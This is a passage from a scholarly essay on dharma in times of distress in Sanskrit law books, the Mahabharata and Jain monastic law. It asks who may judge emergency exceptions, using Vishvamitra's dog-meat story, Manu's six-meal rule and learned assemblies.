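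The reading is plausible but uncertain because the verse is very difficult. In Bowles's translation, Vishvamitra is satisfied that the body is separate from what belongs to the intellect. This is a belief about how human beings are made, whereas Manu seems to mean satisfaction with a way of acting. The belief supports the act because it leads Vishvamitra to conclude that eating like a dog-cooker will not turn him into one. But a learned man can be satisfied with a theory because it suits him, and this theory permits what Vishvamitra wants to do.

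It is also unclear how the last source could overrule an earlier one. Nothing in Manu's list suggests that a man's satisfaction can overrule the law texts, which forbid the meat. But the law texts also permit a man in danger of death to eat almost anything, so Vishvamitra has a better case if he claims only to judge that he is in such danger. A trained person could then decide when an existing exception applies, but could not create a new one.

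This is roughly the role of vijnanabala, the power of discriminating judgement that Bhishma recommends for bad times. Bowles explains it as the ability of properly learned Brahmins to see how dharma applies when circumstances limit what they can do. It involves weighing scripture against need. Bhishma recommends it twice, in almost the same words. The first time (12.130.3), he is speaking about a Brahmin, but when he introduces the dog-meat story (12.139.11), it is less clear whether he means a Brahmin, a king or both.

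In the next chapter of the epic, Bhishma explains why texts alone are not enough. Yudhishthira calls the story terrible, "like a lie that can't be believed", and asks whether this is the bandit's law that he ought to shun (12.140.1). Bhishma answers that instruction in dharma does not come from the pure sacred tradition alone, and that a king cannot manage with the dharma of a single school. He adds that the path sometimes divides in two, and that a person should know from the start that a matter can be understood in two ways (12.140.8). Nilakantha, a commentator on the epic, gives the example of a man who protects a thief. Not hurting anyone is dharma, but protecting a thief is wrong, and someone has to decide which of these two sound principles comes first.

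Bowles concludes that a king may also use this kind of judgment, though Bhishma then sets conditions that preserve the Brahmins' authority. Bhishma says that some people who judge this way understand correctly and others incorrectly, and the Sanskrit terms for both groups contain vijnana, the word for discernment in vijnanabala. Yudhishthira learns that he needs discernment and that some people who have it go wrong, but Bhishma gives him no test for telling which kind of person he is dealing with.

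### The Jain rule that an experienced monk decides

The groups that Medhatithi's objector dismisses include the Nirgranthas, as the Jains were formerly called. Jainism is an Indian religion that rejects the authority of the Veda and demands much of its monks, above all that they avoid harming any living being. Its monastic law also limits who may judge an exception, and its procedure is more developed than anything in Manu's list. The fullest evidence comes from the Shvetambaras, the branch whose monks wear white.

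*Jaina Monastic Jurisprudence* (Deo 1960) describes how this law works. Its main sources are the Chedasutras, a group of six texts on monastic discipline. Those that deal with breaches and punishments do so very briefly, without giving the reasons for a rule or the procedure for applying it. For the reasons and procedures, Deo relies on later commentaries, especially those on the Nishitha and the Brihatkalpa. The material accumulated over many centuries and is hard to date, so it does not describe any single monastery at a particular time.

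The commentators call a general rule utsarga and an exception apavada, the word Vishvamitra uses when he defends eating the dog meat. An article in *Jain Journal* (1992) describes utsarga as the absolute, ideal side of the moral code and apavada as its practical, flexible side, and argues that a healthy system needs both. Deo agrees that either can be taken too far. A lax monk would like to use exceptions often, while a rigid one would rather die than use any. Yudhishthira seems to have had similar errors in mind when he answered Sanjaya.

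A Jain monk who wants an exception may not decide for himself whether it applies unless he is qualified. The decision belongs to a gitartha, the texts' term for a senior monk who is both well versed in monastic conduct and experienced. Deo, who summarises the rule from a modern preface to the Nishitha by the Jain scholar-monk Amara Muni, writes that it stopped lax monks from using exceptions for their own convenience.

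The rule also helps unlearned people, whom Bhishma's advice leaves out. An unlearned Jain monk can still benefit from an exception if someone with more training applies it to him, though in a famine like Vishvamitra's he might not find such a person.

The Jain reason for allowing exceptions at all is close to Vishvamitra's. Deo quotes two verses under which a monk must protect his self-control by every means, but must protect himself if he would otherwise die, because he needs his body to practise self-control. A monk who saves his life is not guilty if his mind is pure, and by staying alive he can also perform a penance. Prescribing penance for someone who is not guilty is a little odd, but Vishvamitra also argued that eating the meat was no sin and promised to atone for it.

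The Jain version of the argument has a firmer limit. A monk may use an exception only for the sake of self-control, and using one for any other reason is a deliberate transgression. Two monks could therefore eat the same forbidden food, and only one would have broken the rule, because their motives differed. Deo says the law aimed to punish the motive behind a breach, not the helpless victim of circumstances.

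The law also let a teacher discipline monks who mocked or condemned another monk for an abnormal act when they knew about the emergency that had caused it. The commentaries similarly protect a nun who had been raped. Her community kept her in the monastery, looked after her, suspended her duties until her child was weaned, and imposed a penance on anyone who taunted her. These provisions address the risk that strict review will leave honest people too ashamed to claim an exception they need. If the Chandala had been a monk under this law, he might have been disciplined for calling a man greedy, since he never denied that the man was starving.

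### Who certifies the training

Any version of this view needs some way to establish who has been trained, and the Jain order had one. According to Deo, a new monk served a probation of up to six months before he was confirmed, and its length depended on his behaviour and his senior's opinion of it. The order recognised three kinds of elder, namely men of sixty, monks of twenty years' standing, and those who knew particular texts well. The teacher at the head of a group needed both scholarship and good character.

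A great advantage of these standards is that other people judge whether a monk meets them. Someone in distress cannot falsely claim to have been a monk for twenty years if everyone knows when he arrived. His colleagues have also seen how he behaves when he is tired, hungry or bored, which is better evidence of his self-control than an examination in the texts would be.

The epic has nothing as orderly. Vishvamitra claims authority as a learned man, and his evidence is his name, which the Chandala recognises at once. The Chandala calls him the finest knower of dharma (12.139.56) while urging him not to abandon it. Vishvamitra had earned his reputation in part, since he was born a Kshatriya and became a Brahmin through austerities. But his life was exceptional, and most people in the world of the law books had no such route to authority.

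The Chandala could never qualify to trust his own judgment. David White, a historian of religion whom Bowles cites, says that the Chandala cannot comprehend a special law for extraordinary situations. Bowles agrees, and explains that in this strain of Brahmin thought the Chandala's nature makes him incapable of understanding it. On Bowles's reading, the Chandala's rigid appeal to the texts shows that he does not understand dharma, which confirms that he belongs outside it.

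The debate itself does not support this view very well, since the Chandala finds the flaw in Vishvamitra's precedent. He may still be wrong about whether a dying man should eat, but if so, it is probably not because he cannot reason about exceptions. A society that certifies people by birth will trust some bad judges and ignore some good ones, and it will have trouble discovering either mistake because the people it ignores are the ones who would point them out.

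Even a fairer system has to rely on trained people to recognise training in others. This can work, as it does when surgeons certify surgeons, but outsiders can eventually notice if that profession has gone wrong because they can see whether patients live or die. Dharma as Medhatithi defines it produces no visible results. If the learned gradually became too lenient with one another, each new generation would learn the leniency as part of its training.

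Something like this may have happened with clothing in Jain monasteries. The introduction to an edition of the Nishitha, *Agam 24 Chhed 01 Nishith Sutra Part 01 Sthanakvasi*, says that Shvetambara monks first wore clothes as an exception, which later became a general rule. Monks of the other main branch, the Digambaras, went naked and considered this compulsory. The two branches disagree about the original rule, so the example does not prove that the Shvetambaras were lax. But the introduction presents it as part of a wider pattern in which social change and pressing circumstances turn exceptions into rules. The gitartha could stop an individual monk from abusing an exception, but was much less likely to notice a change that all his colleagues had accepted.

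### Whether learning makes a person honest about his needs

The texts partly reflect the difference between learning and honesty. Medhatithi's commentary names greed and ignorance as separate causes of wrong practice, and study cures only ignorance. The Jain order wanted its seniors to have self-control as well as scholarship. A monk who has gone without food and comfort for years may well be less likely to mistake a wish for a need, because he has felt many strong wishes pass. This is the most persuasive part of the case for trusting the trained, and it depends more on their habits than on their reading.

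Scholarship alone may even make things worse. An ignorant man who steals food can say only that he was hungry, and his neighbours can judge whether that is true. Vishvamitra can add precedents, technical terms and a theory of the body. Most listeners would be unable to answer him, and might give way only because of that.

A trained judge who is honest about his own appetites can still favour his own institution. Jain monks did not normally ordain a boy under eight, but the commentary on the Nishitha allows it when the community has something to gain. In its example, a minister offers to do the monks a service if they will take a child of his who lacks lucky marks or was born under an unlucky star. Another commentary similarly allows the ordination of a eunuch, whom the order would normally refuse, if he is a skilled physician or in favour with the king.

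Deo admires the practical foresight in these provisions, and a religious order that offended a king could be in danger. But a father wanting to be rid of his son is not an emergency for the monks. They receive a favour from a powerful man, while most of the harm falls on the child. The seniors were there to stop lax monks from bending rules for their own convenience, but here the order itself bent a rule for convenience. This can happen without any individual monk being greedy.

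Jain law did give a senior some reason to be careful about approving claims of distress. In the five great vows, a monk promises not to commit a forbidden act, make someone else commit it or consent when someone else does. A senior who knowingly approved a false claim would therefore seem to share in the breach. The vows would restrain him less if he sincerely believed the claim, and he would find some claims easier to believe than others.

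The hardest case is a qualified monk who needs an exception himself. Deo notes that certain senior officers, but not their juniors, could live alone for a night or two, and takes this as a sign of how much the order trusted their self-control. If such a monk fell ill or ran out of food while alone, he would have the training to decide whether he could break a rule, but nobody senior to ask. He would be in much the same position as Vishvamitra outside the hut, except that he would have to face his colleagues when he returned.

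## The view that the rules should define the emergency in advance

The law books also limit how much a person has to decide alone in distress, by setting out in advance what he may do, in what order and within what limits. The person writing such a rule is not under the pressure of hunger, and other people can learn the rule and notice when somebody goes beyond it. The rules are exact about what a person in distress may do, but only a few are exact about when he may begin.

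### Gautama's order of livelihoods

Chapter 7 of Gautama's manual consists of twenty-six short rules, which Bowles translates in full. Almost all of them are for Brahmins, and together they form a procedure:

1. A Brahmin may study the Veda under a teacher who is not a Brahmin. He must walk behind this teacher and obey him, but when the course ends the Brahmin becomes the more honourable of the two (7.1-3).
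2. He may keep to his own occupations but work for people of any class, by officiating at their sacrifices, teaching them or accepting their gifts (7.4-5).
3. If that is impossible, he may live as a Kshatriya (7.6).
4. If that is impossible too, he may live as a Vaishya, with many restrictions on what he sells (7.7-21).
5. If none of this will support him, he may live in any way except as a Shudra (7.22).
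6. When his life is in danger, some authorities let him do even a Shudra's work, though he must not mix with Shudras or eat forbidden food (7.23-24). He may also use weapons (7.25).

In Georg Buhler's nineteenth-century translation, which Sacred Texts reproduces, a Brahmin may take up a Kshatriya's work only "on failure of" his own, and a Vaishya's only on failure of both. A Brahmin who has lost his pupils must therefore look for new ones among people he would normally turn away before he can go into trade.

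The restrictions on trade are the most detailed part of the chapter. A Brahmin may not sell perfumes, seasonings, cooked food, sesame, linen, skins, dyed clothes, milk, fruit, flowers, medicines, honey, meat, water, poisons or animals for slaughter. He may not sell human beings or pregnant cows under any circumstances. He may barter seasonings for seasonings and animals for animals, and he may exchange raw food for the same amount of cooked food if he means to eat it immediately.

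Apastamba gives a similar list. In Wisdom Library's *Apastamba Dharma-sutra*, he first says that trade is not lawful for a Brahmin, then allows it in distress. The goods he forbids include weapons and "the hope of rewards for meritorious deeds". A Brahmin may sell rice or sesame only if he has grown it himself.

Nobody has fully explained these lists. Bowles suggests that they may be meant to let a Brahmin live like a Vaishya without becoming one, but he admits that this does not explain the particular items. The legal historian J. D. M. Derrett, whom he cites, suspects a Jain influence. The lists do make a Brahmin's conduct easy to check, because his neighbours can see whether he is selling meat even if they don't know whether he really had to open a stall.

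Gautama's procedure is less consistent when life is at stake. If a Brahmin may live as a Kshatriya as soon as his own work fails, it is odd that he needs separate permission to use weapons when his life is in danger, because fighting is a Kshatriya's work. Baudhayana even reports that Gautama rejected the Kshatriya's livelihood for Brahmins because its duties are too cruel for them. The ban on forbidden food is also hard to reconcile with the stories of starving sages. If it applies to every Brahmin whose life is in danger, Vishvamitra should not have resorted to dog meat.

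### What Manu adds

Manu's main passage on distress (10.81-131) keeps Gautama's order of livelihoods and extends the rules to all four classes. In Fordham University's *The Laws of Manu, c. 1500 BCE*, which also uses Buhler's translation, a Brahmin who cannot live by his own occupations may live as a Kshatriya, because that class is next in rank. If he cannot do that either, he may farm and keep cattle like a Vaishya.

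In the next verse, Manu tells him to carefully avoid farming. He says some people think highly of it, but virtuous people blame it because the iron-tipped plough injures the earth and the creatures in it (10.83-84). A hungry Brahmin who consulted these verses would learn that he may farm and that he should avoid it. He could reconcile the verses by farming only when he has no cattle to keep, but Manu does not tell him to.

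Manu prefers a Brahmin to stay in his own three occupations, even if he has to work for contemptible people (10.101-111). Here Manu is stricter than Gautama. As Bowles explains, Manu lets a Brahmin in distress accept gifts from anyone, including a Shudra of the lowest birth, but lets him teach and sacrifice only for people who have undergone the purifying rites. Accepting gifts is the worst of the three occupations because it brings him into contact with everybody.

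Manu also specifies how quickly a Brahmin loses his standing through forbidden trade. One who sells meat, salt or lac (a resin) falls at once. One who sells milk becomes a Shudra in three days, and one who willingly sells the other forbidden goods becomes a Vaishya in seven nights (10.92-93). A Kshatriya in distress may sell all these things. People in distress may generally take up the work of a lower class, but Manu tells the king to banish anyone who greedily takes up the work of a higher one (10.95-96). Shudras gain little from the passage, since Bowles finds that their rules for distress hardly differ from their ordinary ones.

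All this leaves the start of the emergency almost as undefined as before. A Brahmin may begin when he is "unable to subsist" by his own work, and he still decides for himself when he has reached that point. A commentator on Narada's later law book is a little more definite. According to his note in the copy at Heidelberg University Library, a Brahmin who cannot support his family may live as a Kshatriya and, during a drought or famine, even as a Vaishya. Living as a Vaishya, the larger departure, thus depends on an event the whole district can see. This comes closer than Manu's passage to distinguishing a public calamity from a private one, although the commentator does not say that a private misfortune can never justify trade.

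### Rules that lapse in distress and rules that do not

Manu also mentions distress in many individual rules elsewhere in his book, and Bowles identifies two formulas in these rules. One is anapadi, "when not in distress", which makes a rule lapse in an emergency. For example, unless they are in distress, a Brahmin must choose a livelihood that does little or no harm to living things, and a twice-born man (a member of one of the three higher classes) must recite the Veda regularly and not eat meat against the rules (4.2, 4.100, 5.33). Someone who fouls the royal road pays a fine, but if he was in distress he only has to clean it up (9.282-283).

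The other formula, apady api ("even in distress"), keeps a rule in force during an emergency. Manu says that even in distress, a Brahmin may not have ritual or marital ties with people who have missed their initiation (2.40). He also says that no story mentions a Brahmin or Kshatriya with a Shudra wife, even when he was in distress (3.14). A king must not make Brahmins angry even in the deepest distress, because they could instantly destroy him and his army (9.313). Narada lets a Vaishya lend money at interest to get through a calamity, but forbids a Brahmin to do so, however terrible his situation (1.98).

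When a rule lapses in distress, someone has to decide whether there is any distress. A lawgiver who distrusts people's claims can avoid this by making the rule hold even in distress, so that the act is wrong either way. Few protections against false claims are simpler, but this one harms people whose distress is real, and the lawgiver chooses which of them it harms. Manu, writing largely for Brahmins, forbids the king to provoke them even when he desperately needs money that they have.

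Medhatithi applies the same idea to a rule that lacks the phrase. Manu says that a Kshatriya may never take a Brahmin's property (11.18). In Jha's translation of the commentary, Medhatithi takes "never" to mean not even in the greatest distress, and says that the rule also covers Vaishyas and Shudras. A starving man may take from a Brahmin only if the Brahmin is a robber or neglects his duties. Any rule without an exception might likewise hold even in distress, so someone in distress would need to know how commentators read it.

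Bowles's suggestion that apaddharma had made people lax is based on older rules that lack the phrase "even in distress". Apastamba and Vasishtha have rules similar to Manu's ban on ties with the uninitiated, and Vasishtha has one similar to the verse about Shudra wives, but none of these rules includes the phrase. Narada uses the name "arrow back" for a Brahmin who so enjoys living as a Kshatriya that he continues after the distress has passed. A commentator explains the name as meaning a professional soldier (1.56).

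This evidence shows that the writers worried about abuse, but it doesn't show how common abuse was. They may have added the phrase because readers now knew of apaddharma as a general category and might have assumed it covered everything. Bowles draws the more cautious conclusion that the contrast between ordinary rules and rules for distress was becoming more widely used. Both explanations could be true, since a familiar excuse is easier to abuse.

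### The seventh meal

A few rules define when the emergency begins. Narada lists five calamities that allow a woman to remarry: her husband has disappeared, died, renounced the world, become impotent or lost his caste (12.97). Manu forbids a man to sleep with his brother's wife except in distress, which here means that there is no male offspring (9.58). Satyavati's appeal to Bhishma also rested on the lack of an heir, which nobody at court could have doubted.

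The *Manusmriti* defines an emergency most exactly in the case of hunger. In Buhler's translation, someone who has missed six meals (three days without food, at two meals a day) may take food when the seventh is due. He must take it from a man who neglects his sacred duties, and he may not store any for the next day (11.16). He may take it from a threshing-floor, a field, a house or wherever he finds it, but he must confess if the owner asks (11.17). A close parallel in the *Mahabharata*, as translated by Enjoy Learning Sanskrit, has the same count of meals and the same ban on saving food (12.159.11).

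The ban on saving limits what a man can gain by lying. A man who lies about his hunger gets one meal, but a man who lies about losing his livelihood may spend years in a trade that was closed to him. Manu sets a similar limit elsewhere, when he lets a learned Brahmin without a livelihood take enough raw food for one night from a Shudra (4.223, in Jha's text).

The Sanskrit is more ambiguous than Buhler's translation. Enjoy Learning Sanskrit applies the phrase about the next day in Manu's verse to the hungry man, who lives by not planning for tomorrow. The rule would then cover only people who keep no stores, and would not directly limit how much they take. Buhler's reading, which does limit the amount, fits the next verse better, because a man taking from a threshing-floor could easily carry off more than a meal.

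The rule is much vaguer about whom a person may take food from than about how many meals he must have missed. Buhler's "man who neglects his sacred duties" translates a word that could also mean a man of low actions. The taker has to decide who fits the description, and he has an obvious reason to think badly of whoever has food.

The rules on taking property for a sacrifice are more specific about whom it may be taken from. Manu permits a sacrificer who lacks one requisite to take it from a Vaishya who has many cattle but neither sacrifices nor drinks soma, the ritual drink (11.11-12). Gautama, whom Jha quotes for comparison, specifies the number of cattle. To pay for a wedding or a required rite, a man may take money from someone who owns a hundred cows and has not laid a sacred fire, or who owns a thousand and does not drink soma (18.24-27). Such a person can afford the loss, and his neighbours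 can check how many cows he has. The six-meal rule has no such test of wealth, so it could allow a thief to take food from an irreligious man who is nearly as hungry as he is.

The duty to confess also leaves open who asks and how much the man must tell. In the literal version in Enjoy Learning Sanskrit's *manu-smṛtiḥ*, he declares the matter "to the one who asks, if he indeed asks", and Buhler supplies "the owner" and "deed and its cause" in brackets. Buhler is probably right about the cause, since a man who admitted the taking without mentioning his hunger would only be confessing to theft. But the duty begins only when someone asks, so a man who takes grain from a deserted threshing-floor never has to explain himself if nobody misses it.

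Even so, a duty to answer is a safeguard, because the owner may have seen the man eating the day before or know that his brother has a full granary. Vishvamitra met this condition in the hut by telling the Chandala truthfully what he had come for. The Chandala then refused him, and Manu's rule does not cover refusal. It requires the taker to be honest with the owner but not to get the owner's consent. In chapter 79 of Book 12, by contrast, Bhishma says that an exchange of goods is dharma when both sides want it, but not when one side uses force. The passage, translated in Vedapath's *Adhyaya 79*, is about Brahmins who have to trade in distress.

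### The king's inquiry

Manu then says that a righteous king must not punish the man, because a Brahmin goes hungry only through the king's "want of care", in Buhler's translation of the *Manusmriti* (11.21). The king must find out how many people depend on the man, consider his learning and conduct, and give him an allowance out of the royal property (11.22). The king must also protect him, and in return receives a share of the man's spiritual merit (11.23).

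Medhatithi imagines this as a court case. In Jha's translation, someone brings the man before the king on a charge of theft, and the king lets him go because royal folly caused his hunger. The man pays no fine and receives an income. The ordinary fine for stealing grain, vegetables or fruit is a hundred, or fifty if the thief has tried to conciliate the owner (8.331, in Jha's version).

The king's allowance deals with the cause of the theft, which punishment would not, and gives an honest man a good reason to confess. It also makes a second claim of hunger much harder to believe, because a man the king supports should not be missing six meals.

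It also gives a dishonest man a reason to confess, since a convincing story could earn him a living. The king's questions about dependants, learning and conduct would help him decide whether the man deserves support and how much to give, but they do not establish whether the man missed six meals. Medhatithi limits the pardon to thefts "under the circumstances above described", so the king presumably has to satisfy himself about the hunger, but neither Medhatithi nor Manu explains how. The king is also not a neutral judge, because if he believes the man, he accepts the blame for the hunger and the cost of ending it. But Manu gives him a reason not to be too sceptical, by warning that a kingdom where a learned Brahmin starves will soon starve too (7.134, in Jha's translation).

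Two commentators on the sacrifice rule, Narayana and Nandana, go further and give the decision to the king from the start. Jha reports that in their reading it is the king who may take the missing article from the Vaishya, and that a parallel passage in the Mahabharata supports them. The sacrificer would then have to persuade the king that he needs the article before anyone loses property. This would work for a sacrifice, which can usually wait, but a man who has gone three days without food may not be able to reach the king.

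Medhatithi prefers to let the sacrificer take the article himself, even by stealing it, and he points out that the rule works only if the king knows it. A king who did not know that the law permits the theft would punish the sacrificer as an ordinary thief, so nobody would try it. An exception written down in advance thus protects the person who uses it as well as the person he might cheat. Vishvamitra, by contrast, had to argue for his exception in the middle of the night with a man who had just threatened to kill him.

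### How much room remains for a false claim

The six-meal rule leaves far less room for a false claim than Gautama's test of a failed livelihood. Someone who has missed two meals has not met it, even if he feels as hungry as other people do after six. But it is hard to watch a man for three days to confirm that he hasn't eaten, so he usually reports the number himself.

Manu does not trust such a man's word in other matters. Bowles notes that Manu bars from testifying in court anyone who is distressed, suffering from hunger or thirst, or exhausted (8.67). A defender of the rule could answer that a court can find other witnesses to a debt, whereas the hungry man may be the only person who knows whether he has eaten. That explains why the rule has to rely on his word, but it does not make his word more reliable.

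The count also measures only whether he has eaten, not why. A man who chose to fast for three days with food at home would satisfy the wording. So would one who had never tried begging, although Vishvamitra begged through the whole hamlet before he thought of stealing. Medhatithi notices a similar gap in the sacrifice rule. He finds nothing to show whether the sacrificer must already have begun the rite or need only intend to perform one. If intention is enough, anyone can create the need by planning a sacrifice he cannot afford.

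Any fixed number will also be wrong for some people. A sick child may be in danger long before the sixth missed meal, while many healthy adults could survive well past it. The general permission in 10.104 partly makes up for this, because it lets anyone whose life is in danger accept food from anyone, however many meals he has missed. But that verse covers accepting food from a willing owner. For taking food from an owner who may not be willing, Manu uses the stricter six-meal test. Whether or not he planned it, this is sensible, because taking food by mistake deprives someone else of it.

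The authorities also disagree, so a desperate or dishonest man who knows several law books can follow whichever suits him and truthfully say that he obeyed a rule. Gautama twice reports that "some" hold a different view, once on which goods a Brahmin may sell and once on whether he may do a Shudra's work to save his life. According to a note to Narada's next verse, in the copy at Sacred Texts, a Brahmin must never accept food from everybody, even in distress, which is nearly the opposite of what Manu permits.

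Finally, someone will always meet a case that no author foresaw, and he can then try to work out what the rules are meant to preserve. Baudhayana, for instance, tells the twice-born to offer water to the gods, sages and ancestors every morning, but not from a tank or well, because its builder would then share in the offering. In distress they may use such water (2.5.4-7). Bowles infers that the offering matters more than the source of the water, because making the offering helps to distinguish the higher classes from Shudras. Similarly, a man who has completed his Vedic studies must observe a long list of rules, but Gautama says that in distress he need keep them only in his mind (9.67), so nobody else can check whether he does.

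A person could extend this reasoning to a new case by keeping the most important part of a duty and giving up the rest, but he would have to judge for himself which part that is. Bhishma seems to accept that fixed rules need this kind of judgment. In chapter 79 he lists goods that a Brahmin must avoid selling "in every circumstance", among them salt, sesame, honey and cooked food, and threatens him with hell for selling them. Later in the chapter, in Vedapath's translation, he says that place and time can turn dharma into adharma and adharma into dharma. He then names three occasions on which a Brahmin may take up weapons: to protect himself, to stop disorder among the classes, and to subdue people who are hard to control. A Brahmin can usually tell when someone is attacking him, but he has no numerical threshold for judging the other two occasions.

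## The view that the learned and custom should decide

A person in distress who cannot tell whether a rule still binds him can rely on the judgment of people who know the rules better and are not in distress. He can put his question to an assembly of them, or follow customs that good people settled before he was born. Either way, the decision no longer rests only with someone who stands to gain from it. Bhishma seems to recommend something like this in chapter 140 of Book 12, just after telling the story of Vishvamitra and the dog meat.

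### Bhishma's reply to Yudhishthira

Vishvamitra took forbidden food from a man who had refused to give it to him, and Bhishma used him as an example of good judgment. Yudhishthira asks what act he would still have to avoid if something so horrible can count as duty. In Ganguli's translation, *Mahabharata Santi Parva*, he also asks why people should not respect robbers, and says that the ties that bind him to morality have loosened. His worry is reasonable, because if a learned man's judgment can make Vishvamitra's act right, it is hard to name an act it could not.

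Bhishma first tells the king to prepare. Dharma and adharma sometimes look like each other, and a man who doesn't know this will be confused when he faces a real case. A king should therefore work out where people confuse them "before the occasion comes", and use his judgment when it does. Preparing early helps with the problem of motive, because a king who thinks about emergency taxes in a good year is not yet short of money. But it doesn't help him judge whether the current year is a bad one. Bhishma adds that ordinary people will misunderstand what the king does at such a time. If so, public disapproval is weak evidence that he has gone wrong, and he needs critics who know more than the public.

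Bhishma then attacks some learned people. In Ganguli's translation, they study only to earn a living, run down other people's knowledge to advertise their own, and use "mere pretexts" to cast off the morality that good and wise men have established. He calls them "traders in learning" and Rakshasas, a kind of demon, among men. He seems to be describing people who use their education to excuse whatever they want to do.

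Bowles thinks Bhishma mainly has the opposite fault in mind. On his reading, these people "plunder" the texts by insisting on a few strict passages and ignoring the practical knowledge that a king needs. Examples would be the Chandala, who kept citing the law against eating dog, and Yudhishthira when he clings to non-violence. Bowles adds that the word for traders is a pointed criticism of Brahmin experts, who were not supposed to trade. Both readings describe an expert, whether strict or lax, who quotes only the part of the tradition that suits him.

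One remedy for selective quotation is to have experts speak before other experts. Bowles finds this remedy in the next few verses (12.140.19-20). In his reading, Bhishma says that even a learned man cannot work out dharma alone. He must discuss it in an assembly, and his conclusion then has the support of tradition, intellect and discussion. The separate texts "become invisible", which Bowles takes to mean that the discussion absorbs them. The ruling then becomes an authority that people can later cite.

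Ganguli's version is almost the reverse, with Bhishma expecting a wise man to discover on his own what morality requires of good people, and no mention of an assembly. Bhishma warns only that even a wise man's statements about morality are worthless if he makes them in anger, confusion or ignorance. Ganguli worked before the critical edition existed, so he may have translated a different wording. The commentator Nilakantha also understood the disputed word as an assembly, which gives Bowles some support. Even so, the passage is too uncertain to prove that Bhishma wanted a panel to approve every exception.

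Ganguli's version does give outsiders some say. Bhishma says that if an ignorant person's words make sense, people come to regard them as wise. He also quotes Ushanas, a sage who taught the demons, as saying that scriptures are not scriptures if they cannot stand the test of reason. By that standard, Vishvamitra should have answered the Chandala's objection about Agastya instead of comparing the Chandala to a croaking frog.

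### The one rule that a king must never break

Near the end of the chapter, Yudhishthira asks whether there is any rule a king should never violate. Bhishma answers that the king should always worship Brahmins who are learned, devoted to penance and well behaved by the standards of the Veda, and should treat them as he treats the gods. In Ganguli's translation, such Brahmins are like nectar when pleased and like poison when angry.

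This rule could protect the check on the king. A ruler who may set aside every other rule in a crisis will be tempted to harm the people who could tell him there is no crisis. If he may never harm them, they can contradict him safely. Bhishma also tells the king to appoint ministers who know the Veda, so he would have someone at hand to ask. The protection covers only Brahmins who are also learned, austere and of good conduct.

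But the reasons Bhishma gives Yudhishthira have little to do with good advice. He says that angry Brahmins can do the king many kinds of harm and that pleasing them will make him famous. The ministers must also be high-born, and Bowles notes that the same passage warns against raising low-born people to higher positions. If Bhishma had only wanted to protect honest criticism, he could have extended the rule to any competent critic.

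The rule may also exempt learned Brahmins from review of their own exceptions. The Sanskrit of Yudhishthira's question is ambiguous, and Bowles suggests he may be asking whether there is anything bandits do that Brahmins must never do. On that reading, Bhishma's answer amounts to no, and the king has no jurisdiction over a wise Brahmin who decides, as Vishvamitra did, that he has to break a rule. Nobody outside their own class would then check the learned, who themselves check the king.

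Bowles thinks the Brahmins' self-interest is obvious, since they very probably composed the chapter. The rule can still have value, because a self-interested adviser can be right. But as Bhishma words it, the rule protects Brahmins as a class at least as much as it protects the check. Bowles also cites Richard Lariviere, a historian of Hindu law, who found a text that instead makes the king the final judge in matters of dharma.

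### Who counts as learned

Baudhayana ranks the practice of shishtas third among the sources of dharma. In Hinduwebsite's *The Baudhayana Dharma Sustra, Part 1*, he defines a shishta as someone who is free from envy, pride, greed, hypocrisy, arrogance, perplexity and anger, and is content with a ten-day store of grain (1.1.5). A shishta has also studied the Veda with its appendages and knows how to draw inferences from it (1.1.6).

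The amount of grain a man keeps is a good test of greed because other people can see it, whereas they cannot see whether he is free from envy. Even a man who only pretends to be content has to go without something to pass the test. Some commentators took the word to mean grain for six days and others grain for a year, but a man with a year's grain has not shown much restraint. A strict limit also has a drawback, because a judge with only ten days' food would be among the first to go hungry in a long famine, and would then have the same interest in a lenient ruling as the people who came to him.

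When no shishtas are available, an assembly of at least ten decides disputed points of law (1.1.7). This is the parishad. Baudhayana's ten consist of:

- four men who each know one of the four Vedas
- an expert in Mimamsa, the discipline of interpreting Vedic texts
- a man who knows the sciences that support Vedic study
- a man who recites the works on sacred law
- three Brahmins from three different stages of life (1.1.8)

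Manu's assembly is similar, but it has experts in three Vedas instead of four, and it includes a logician and a specialist in etymology (12.111). Manu requires ten members. Buhler's translation lists three people who each know one Veda, which makes ten, while Jha's lists one person who knows all three, which makes only eight. Buhler's version appears in a digital copy of Rhys Davids and Oldenberg's *Vinaya Texts*, which also has the next verse, where three men who each know one Veda form the smallest assembly (12.112).

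Members with different skills would help to catch different mistakes. One might notice that a speaker has misquoted the Veda, and another that his conclusion does not follow. Someone in such a group would probably have known why Agastya ate Vatapi. But the group is an assembly of scholars, and neither Manu nor Baudhayana reserves a place in it for the kind of person whose food a starving Brahmin might take.

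Baudhayana allows a much smaller assembly. Five men may decide, or three, or one who is blameless, but a thousand fools may not (1.1.9). He compares an unlearned Brahmin to a wooden elephant or a leather antelope, which are animals only in name (1.1.10). Even many thousands of Brahmins cannot form an assembly if they don't know the Veda and make their living from the name of their class (1.1.16).

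In his commentary on Manu, in Jha's translation, Medhatithi explains the preference for experts by saying that their qualifications matter, not their number. Manu asks for more people only because it may be hard to find one person with all the qualifications, and Manu later accepts the ruling of a single Brahmin who is learned in the Veda (12.113). This makes sense if people learn dharma from texts, because a thousand people who have never studied a rule cannot discover it by voting but can learn it from one person who has.

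Baudhayana says that one man must not rule alone in a doubtful case, however learned he may be, because the path of dharma is narrow and hard to find, and many gates lead to it (1.1.12). According to a note in Hinduwebsite's copy, the gates are the Vedas, the law texts and the practice of shishtas, and there are many because the texts exist in several versions and practice varies between countries. Medhatithi wants more judges to fill gaps in one man's learning, but on Baudhayana's account even a man without gaps needs colleagues, because he may follow one authority and overlook another. This is the better argument against self-certified exceptions, since Vishvamitra's main weakness was not a lack of education.

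Baudhayana's rule that one man must not decide alone is hard to reconcile with his acceptance, three verses earlier, of a single blameless man. Govinda, who wrote a commentary on Baudhayana, reconciles the two by allowing a single learned Brahmin to decide only in cases of the most pressing necessity. The requirement for an assembly therefore has an emergency exception. Someone has to judge whether the necessity is pressing enough, and if the lone Brahmin does so, he is certifying his own authority.

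### Whether the assembly ruled before or after the act

Manu says that nobody should dispute what a proper assembly has declared to be law (12.110), so someone who thinks it has wrongly rejected his claim of distress has no obvious way to appeal. The members do face a religious penalty if they are ignorant and declare a sin to be a duty, because the sin then falls on them, increased a hundredfold (Baudhayana 1.1.11). This might deter a judge who doubts his own learning, but not one who is wrongly confident in it. Baudhayana could add to that confidence two verses later, where he says that whatever Brahmins armed with the Veda propound, even in jest, is the highest law.

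He gives the learned two tasks. The first is to decide disputed points of law, which they could do before anyone acts. A village with a failing harvest could ask what a Brahmin may sell if things get worse, and everyone would then know the answer. The second is to set penances after the act. Whoever sets a penance should consider the offender's constitution, strength, knowledge and age, as well as the time and the deed (1.1.15). If the offender performs it, his sin vanishes as water on a stone dries up in the wind and sun (1.1.14).

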